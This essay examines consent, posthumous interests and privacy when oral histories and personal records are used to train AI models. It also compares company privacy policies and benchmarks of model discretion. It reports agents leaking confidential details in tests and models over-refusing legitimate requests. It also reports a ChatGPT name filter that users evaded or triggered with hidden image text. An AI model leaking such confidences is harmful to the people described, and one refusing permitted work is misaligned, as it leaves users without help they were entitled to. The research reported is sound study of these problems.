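Even perfect consent from the woman would not have covered the neighbour. A similar problem arose in the late 1990s, when Virginia Commonwealth University sent a questionnaire to a woman in a study of twins. Her father opened it and found questions about whether he had suffered from depression or had abnormal genitals. He complained that nobody had asked for his consent. Federal officials concluded that the university's review board should have considered whether relatives counted as research subjects too, and in 2000 they suspended the university's federally funded research on people.

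A rule requiring consent from everyone mentioned would be far too strict. The woman's marriage was part of her life as well as her husband's, and she could not have described it without him. The story about the neighbour raises a different problem if she was passing on a secret, and another if she was making an accusation that might have been wrong. Her right to tell her story justifies her telling it and, within limits, the library's decision to keep it, but it gives a developer no particular reason to use what she said about someone else.

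Recordings made in clinics contain a lot of information about people other than the patient. A child who tells a therapist about her father's temper is talking about a man who may be in the waiting room, and a parent's signature doesn't cover him or the school friend she mentions next. Nobody has promised these people anything, so their claims rest on the arguments from confidence and control, not on a broken promise. A developer can be expected to know that people talk about their families in therapy, and it can limit what its model reveals about them. This may mean excluding whole categories of material, because the people described can't ask to be left out of a collection they have never heard of.

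### The dead

The woman's husband had died before the interview, and she may have died since. Data protection law and federal research rules mostly don't cover the dead, though American medical privacy rules protect a patient's records for fifty years after death. Philosophers disagree about whether dead people have interests to protect.

Epicurus gave the classic argument that the dead cannot be harmed. Death is absent while we exist, and once it comes we no longer exist, so nobody is left for it to harm. Thomas Nagel answered in 1970 that people can be harmed without ever feeling it. For example, a man whose friends despise him behind his back is unfortunate even if he dies believing they admired him. But that man was alive when his friends betrayed him, so a defender of posthumous interests still has to explain who is harmed when the betrayal happens after death.

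George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, writing in the 1980s, said the person harmed is the one who was once alive. The woman cared about how people would use her story, and if someone misuses it after her death, that concern was always going to be frustrated. Pitcher gave an example meant to show that this doesn't require the future to change the past. If the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The disaster would make that description correct without changing Reagan himself.

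Sceptics reply that a true description need not be a harm. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, strongly hoping that she would succeed, and never hearing of her again. If she does succeed, his wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that his own life has gone better. A dead person's wishes might be like this. The best answer is that only wishes about one's own life count, and a narrator's wishes about her life story are plainly of that kind. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that our feelings about harming the dead are really directed at the people we remember, and that a dead person's wishes should guide us only when other values support them. On her view, a developer who ignored the woman's terms after her death would have wronged no one, unless someone living had a reason to care.

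Living people often have an interest in the material. If the woman mentioned that her husband's illness ran in his family, their children have an interest in what she said. Living narrators also notice how archives treat promises to the dead, and may say less if they expect the archive to ignore the promises it made to them. This indirect argument is useful, but it gives no reason to keep a promise to the dead when nobody would notice that it was broken. Anyone who thinks the undiscovered nap in a stranger's bed was a wrong will probably prefer Pitcher's view.

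Whichever view is right, the claims of the dead have limits. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published them, and few readers wish he had obeyed. A developer would need a comparably good reason to override a dead narrator's known terms, and adding one more interview to a general model's training data is not a good reason. If she left no terms, her interest is weaker and fades as the people who knew her die, which is why people are less troubled by the use of old theses than by the use of a 1988 tape.

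### Six duties, from weakest to strongest

A developer that owes something to people it never dealt with does not necessarily have to leave their material out. Its possible duties range from a few minutes' checking to complete abstention:

1. **Check origin.** Find out where a collection came from and what its custodian told people, in as much detail as the sensitivity of the material warrants.
2. **Honour known limits.** Keep to the terms people agreed to, even if the contract with the custodian omits them.
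3. **Give notice.** Tell people, directly or through the custodian, before training starts.
4. **Offer refusal.** Let them say no while leaving them out is still possible.
5. **Share benefits.** Return money, tools or access to the people or communities who supplied the material.
6. **Abstain.** Leave the material out unless the people concerned have agreed to this use.

The order is rough, because sharing benefits is no substitute for letting people refuse. An individual's share can also be very small. Suppose a developer took in $10 billion and paid all of it out in proportion to the text it had trained on. If the training set held 15 trillion tokens, the payment for a two-hour interview of about 24,000 tokens would be $16. Payments to a community or an archive make more sense, as does free use of a tool the material helped to build.

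Checking where material came from and honouring known limits have the widest support, because the arguments about permission, confidence and complicity all lead to them. The objection about billions of documents affects only how thorough the checking should be. The later duties depend more on one's view of consent and on how the developer got the material. In the table, licensed material comes from a custodian under a contract, scraped material comes from the open web, and donated material is given free of charge by people or archives.

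| View | Licensed | Scraped | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new purpose needs new consent | Abstain unless people agreed to training or agree now | Abstain from confidential material; for pages people chose to make public, honour known limits | Use it as the donor agreed, if the donor had the right to agree |
| Review and safeguards can replace consent | Check origin and honour the conditions of the review; give notice where practicable | Check origin and remove sensitive material; offer refusal where the law requires it | Check origin and have a committee review sensitive collections |
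| The norms of the original setting still apply | Honour the setting's limits; abstain if training would make people less candid there | The same, since being online does not settle what is appropriate | Honour what the donor expected; leave out other people's confidences |
| Narrators and communities keep a say | Give notice, offer refusal and share benefits | Honour community terms; abstain where a community with authority objects | Give notice to living narrators and share benefits with their communities |

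A developer can do the most when it licenses a collection, because the custodian can contact the people in it and the developer can make that a condition of the deal. The developer could also pay for the letters, which would cost little compared with the price of most collections. With scraped material, it usually has no one to write to, so it can do little more to let people refuse than respect a website's settings and keep a list of those who have objected. Neither measure would help the woman of 1988 unless the library acted for her.

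Donated material can mislead a developer because it looks like the easiest case. A man who donates his own diary for training has consented for himself. If he donates his late mother's letters, he may own the paper and the copyright, but his consent doesn't cover the people who wrote to her, some of whom may still be alive.

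## Whether models should treat identifiable people differently

Suppose a developer has looked into the 1988 transcript, found nothing that forbids its use, and trained a model on it. A user then types the woman's name and asks what illness she had. The developer needs to decide separately whether the model should answer, because someone who agrees to help a model learn English has not agreed to let it discuss her health with anyone who asks. Developers already make their models more careful about some people than about others, though they differ in how they decide which people.

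### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can protect people when it chooses training data, when the model answers from what it has learned, and when a user gives the model a document.

Engineers choosing data can usually still see where each page came from, so they can drop a leaked set of therapy notes and keep an oral history archive. Excluding material this way is the most reliable protection, but it is crude. If they remove a 1988 interview to spare a neighbour the speaker mentions, they also lose her description of working at the mill.

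Later, the developer can train the model to decline certain questions. The model keeps any general knowledge it gained, but it has little basis for recognizing those questions except their wording and its memory, which may be wrong.

A user who pastes in the transcript already has the facts, so a summary exposes very little. The danger comes from scale, since someone could upload four hundred transcripts from the town library and ask for a list of everyone who mentioned a mental illness, which would take a person months to compile by hand. Models that search the web are harder to classify, because the user supplies only a name and the model finds the page.

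### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest policy is to treat everyone the same. Anyone can read the library's page or find it with a search engine. Every exception requires software to judge what strangers ought to know, and nobody will notice most of its mistakes. But before the library put the transcript online, the effort of finding and playing the tape protected the woman, even though nobody had planned it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised a similar protection when it let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record, although anyone could have looked up the separate entries in courthouses around the country.

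Another policy is to guard sensitive information, such as health, sex life and home addresses, whoever it concerns. Developers can write and test such a rule fairly easily, but what counts as sensitive varies from person to person. If the woman had brown lung, a disease that mill workers get from cotton dust, her employer had more reason to keep it quiet than she did. AI products also seem better at recognising identifiers than stories. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial AI agents disclose from memory, found that they refused most often to disclose identifiers (31.3 per cent) and seldom refused to disclose preferences (4.8 per cent). That might suit a customer database, but the most private parts of a life story are seldom identifiers.

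A developer could instead distinguish people by public role, with the model answering freely about politicians and celebrities and cautiously about everyone else. American defamation law draws a similar line. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court gave private people more protection because public figures can usually reply through the press and have mostly sought attention. A model is also much more likely to invent things about a mill worker, whose life appears in the training data perhaps once, than about a president, whose life appears thousands of times. But a public role can be brief and local, like that of a woman who led a six-week strike in one town in 1951.

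The remaining policy bases the model's treatment of people on the circumstances in which someone made the material. A model could repeat a diagnosis from a published memoir, take more care with one from an oral history, and never repeat one from a therapist's notes. This policy fits best with the arguments about promises, confidentiality and the norms of a setting, but it is the hardest to carry out.

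### Facts without a source

People often remember who told them that a neighbour had tuberculosis, and whether it was in confidence, but a model's weights ordinarily contain no such record. Suppose a woman's name appears beside her disease in an interview she gave, a newspaper obituary and a stolen hospital file. Training on all three strengthens the same association, and when the model later produces the fact, nothing shows which document it came from.

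Computer scientists who formalised Nissenbaum's theory call the history of who told what to whom a "trace". *Contextual Integrity in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 12 studies, found that researchers applying the theory to language models had mostly left traces out.

Documents that a user supplies are easier, because a model can recognize an interview transcript by its format. Models respond to such signs, but unevenly. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked models who had written various texts. When models declined to name the author of a peer review, they sometimes mentioned the reviewer's anonymity or privacy. They very rarely mentioned either when declining to name the author of Reddit comments, though most people there also write under a pseudonym. Their most common reason for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person.

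Developers could supply some of the missing history by labelling documents before training. For the 1988 transcript, software might add a first line such as "oral history, public library, for scholarly and educational purposes". Gao and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2025, putting each page's web address before its text for most of the training. Their model matched an ordinary one with a third less data, and a user could steer it by adding an address to the prompt. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues had used invented biographies to train a small model to name the document from which it had learned a fact.

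If this worked at full scale, a model could cite the woman's interview as its source, or decline to repeat anything it had learned only from clinical records. But the neighbour's secret has the same label as the woman's own story, so the model could not use the label to treat them differently. A fact with several sources would have several labels. The model could also get the label wrong, and attributing an invented remark to a real interview would be worse than giving no source.

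Labels would be more useful before training, when engineers can sort documents by them and no model has to recall anything. So a developer can reasonably rely on circumstances when it chooses data or handles a user's document, and fall back on how sensitive the information is and the person's public role when the model answers from memory.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets privacy rules based on both how sensitive the information is and the person's public role. A model must not give users anyone's private or sensitive details, even when a web search would turn them up. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. For example, it may give out a mayor's office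 number but not her personal one. Neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch the privacy rule off.

The main exception covers material the user supplies. If someone uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, the model should make one. OpenAI reasons that repeating what a user already has adds minimal risk, and tells the model to assume the user is entitled to share it. But the model should not fill in missing details, or use a link or title from the user to fetch material it would otherwise withhold.

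A user who pastes in the 1988 woman's transcript can get a summary that includes her illness, but one who sends the library's link may not, which is a little odd because copying the page takes only a few seconds. OpenAI also rules out any other exception for sensitive personal data, specifically including historical purposes, so a historian without the transcript gets the same refusal as an acquaintance who is just curious.

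OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Both revisions mainly concerned teenagers and honesty about what models can do, and the summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how closely they do.

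Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for the model to weigh, along with education and access to information. It sets no fixed rules on private people versus public figures, or on facts that are already online. It does forbid businesses that build on Claude from having it take part in illegal privacy violations against their users. Anthropic's *model training notice* explains how personal data may enter training, including data about people who have never used Claude, and what rights those people have.

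A model that exercises judgement could include brown lung in a history of the mill, where it belongs. A fixed rule would at least let the woman's family find out in advance what the model should do. Which approach protects people better depends on how well models judge, which researchers have been testing since 2023.

### Tests of discretion

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first such tests, ConfAIde. In its hardest part, the model read the transcript of an invented meeting. Three people discussed a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem, and mentioned something everyone needed to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joined them. The model had to write a summary for everybody, or a list of tasks for the colleague, that included the deadline and left out the secret. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39 per cent of the time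 and ChatGPT 57 per cent, although both were instructed to protect privacy. GPT-4 did much better on abstract questions about how sensitive people find different kinds of information. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.8, but the correlation fell to 0.1 once the task involved a story about who knew what.

In 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced PrivacyLens, which tests how a model behaves as an assistant with access to someone's messages and files. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of the 493 scenarios and Meta's Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent, despite instructions to be careful.

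Later models still leaked personal facts, especially over many tasks. CIMemories, a 2025 test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model stored facts about a user and asks it to write to various recipients. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69 per cent for leading models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a summary of GPT-5's results, in which violations rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. The rate reached 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts each time. Asking for more privacy made models share everything or nothing.

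In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 AI agents on 117 everyday office and household requests. For example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the supplies are on a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have left out in 67.9 per cent of scenarios. The table gives the results for three of the agents.

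| Model | Included what the task needed | Disclosed too much | Refused | Disclosed too much, when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last column divides the disclosure rate by the share of requests the model did not refuse. For GPT-5.4 that is 18.8 ÷ 58.1, or 32.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused 49 of the 117 requests, all of them legitimate, which makes it look almost as discreet as Claude Opus 4.7 before this adjustment. Researchers call such refusals over-refusal. The software that generated the scenarios kept those in which other models had made mistakes, so the figures are useful for comparing models but exaggerate how often they leak information in ordinary use. All three companies have since released newer models.

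### The price of caution

Some remedies reduce leaks mainly by making the model much less useful. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test that involves sharing images, telling a Mistral model to reason step by step before acting cut its leakage from 82.1 to 8.6 per cent, but it then completed only 13.4 per cent of the legitimate requests. Goel and Gurevych had a second model remove private details from finished drafts. Leakage fell from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but the share of drafts that still contained what the task needed fell from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent, because the second model did not know what the message was for.

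A better remedy was to have the agent state, before writing anything, who the recipient was and what that person should normally receive. Among requests that the agents did not refuse, leakage fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent, while the share of responses that included the necessary information rose from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. So a model can be discreet without becoming much less useful if it can identify who is asking and why.

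Training can also help. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for good decisions on about 700 invented examples. The models disclosed less without getting worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that just prompting models to reason about a setting's norms also reduced leaks, but made their answers less helpful.

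Such gains may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can stop it from following the privacy norms of a setting. An archive that adapts a commercial model to its own interviews should retest the model's discretion afterwards.

Most of these tests use invented people whose details are included in the prompt. The tests are good evidence of how models handle a transcript that a user supplies, but much weaker evidence of how they handle facts about real people learned in training.

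### Three requests about the woman of 1988

The table shows what each policy would imply if a user asked a model to summarise the woman's account of a strike, to describe her illness, or to speak as her.

| Policy | Summarise her account of a strike | Tell me about her illness | Speak as her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Summarise it | Answer | Do so, as for anyone else |
| By sensitivity | Summarise it, leaving out health and family matters | Decline, unless the user supplies the transcript | Do so, but avoid her illness and marriage |
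| By public role | Summarise it; from memory, name her only if she was a known strike leader | Decline, unless the user supplies the transcript | Decline, since she was a private person |
| By circumstances | Summarise it and cite the interview | Answer a reader of the interview, and say that she told an interviewer | Decline unless she agreed; offer her own words |

The strike is the easiest case. If the user supplies the transcript, every policy allows a summary, and a good summary would make clear that this is one person's memory of events decades earlier. Without the transcript, the problem is accuracy, because a model seldom memorises a passage that appeared only once in its training data. It probably has nothing to summarise and should say so. If it can search the library's site, it should work from the page and link to it.

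Whether a model should discuss her illness depends largely on who is asking. Her granddaughter might want to know what runs in the family, a historian might be studying cotton dust, and an insurer might be looking for a reason to deny someone coverage. The model usually can't tell them apart. Declining to answer from memory seems right, since the answer could easily be wrong and a serious enquirer can go to the library. Refusing to discuss the illness with someone who has the transcript open would protect hardly anyone. If the illness was brown lung, refusing would also leave out part of what she said about the mill.

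### Speaking as a real person

The third request is different in kind, because the model would invent statements and present them as hers. Oral historians accept performances based on interviews. The Oral History Association warns narrators that their interviews might become a ballet or an opera, and in *The Laramie Project*, a play about a murder in Wyoming, actors spoke the words of people the play's makers had interviewed. In those cases a writer fixes the script and is responsible for it. A chatbot makes up replies to questions nobody asked the woman, and a user can't easily tell which replies came from the tape.

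Even people who loved someone who has died have to guess what that person would have said. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021, at the sentencing of the man who killed him. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. The AI figure spoke of forgiveness, although Wales said she was not ready to forgive. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. Wales knew her brother well and told the court what she had done, but the script was still her opinion of what he would have said, delivered with his face and voice. Three months later the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had made the AI version to campaign for gun control.

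Strangers can make a chatbot of a real person without asking anyone. In October 2024 Drew Crecente found a chatbot on the website Character.AI that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. He found it only because he had an automatic alert for her name. The company removed the chatbot after he complained.

Famous people have better protection than ordinary people. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video generator, Sora, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips, and it let the representatives of other historical figures ask for the same. OpenAI's rule on private information does the reverse, giving ordinary people more protection than public figures. The woman of 1988 has no estate with lawyers, and her family may never learn that someone has made a chatbot of her.

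People dispute how much the dead can be owed, but imitation also harms the living, who may mistake invented testimony for real testimony. The USC Shoah Foundation avoided this by filming Holocaust survivors answering hundreds of questions each and using software to match a visitor's question to the closest recorded answer. The survivors agreed to this use, and every word is their own. The library could do something similar with the 1988 tape by letting people ask questions and playing them the relevant minute. A model with only the transcript could quote her. If a student wants to write a play about a mill worker, the model can help invent a character who draws on several interviews and isn't named after a real person.

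### History without ordinary people

Historians have a serious objection to this caution. If models answer questions freely about a mill owner because he was a public figure, but refuse to discuss the people who worked for him, users will learn a version of the past that historians have spent decades correcting. In 1963 E. P. Thompson wrote that he wanted to rescue poor weavers and other workers from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Much oral history has the same aim. Refusals also leave no trace in what people read, so readers wouldn't know that the workers had been left out.

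Blocking by name is the clearest example. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers at certain names, including "David Mayer" and "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal, and in 2023 he threatened to sue after ChatGPT wrongly said he had gone to prison for it. The block stopped the false story, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower. It also kept ChatGPT from naming other people who shared a blocked name. One user showed that hiding "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image could make ChatGPT stop mid-answer, so people could use a blocked name to interrupt it deliberately. Users could still get round the filter by asking about a blocked person by description.

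A model can protect a person without suppressing what she said, which partly answers the historians. European law already makes this distinction. In 2014 the EU's highest court let a Spanish lawyer, Mario Costeja González, have Google remove an old newspaper notice about his debts from searches for his name. The notice stayed online, and searches on other subjects could still lead to it. The court added that the result might differ for someone with a role in public life. Similarly, a model could draw on the woman's account when someone asks about the strike, but withhold it when someone types her name and asks what was wrong with her.

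Models hold little information about weavers mainly because they retain best what appears most often in their training data. Famous people would still dominate even if a model answered every question it could. Retrieval does more for ordinary people, because a search can find an interview that exists in a single copy. OpenAI's lack of a historical exception does real damage when a model uses retrieval, since a historian's assistant should be able to open the library's page and discuss everything on it.

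Time limits would also help. The US government keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, then opens them to everyone, including the genealogists and historians who depend on them. A 72-year limit would open the whole 1988 interview to models in 2060, when the neighbour will almost certainly be dead.

Some narrators would object to a model withholding their names. A woman who gave an interview under her own name so that people would remember the strike gains nothing from a model that calls her "a local worker". The library could ask its living narrators whether they want models to name them, and publish each answer with the transcript in a form that developers' software can read.
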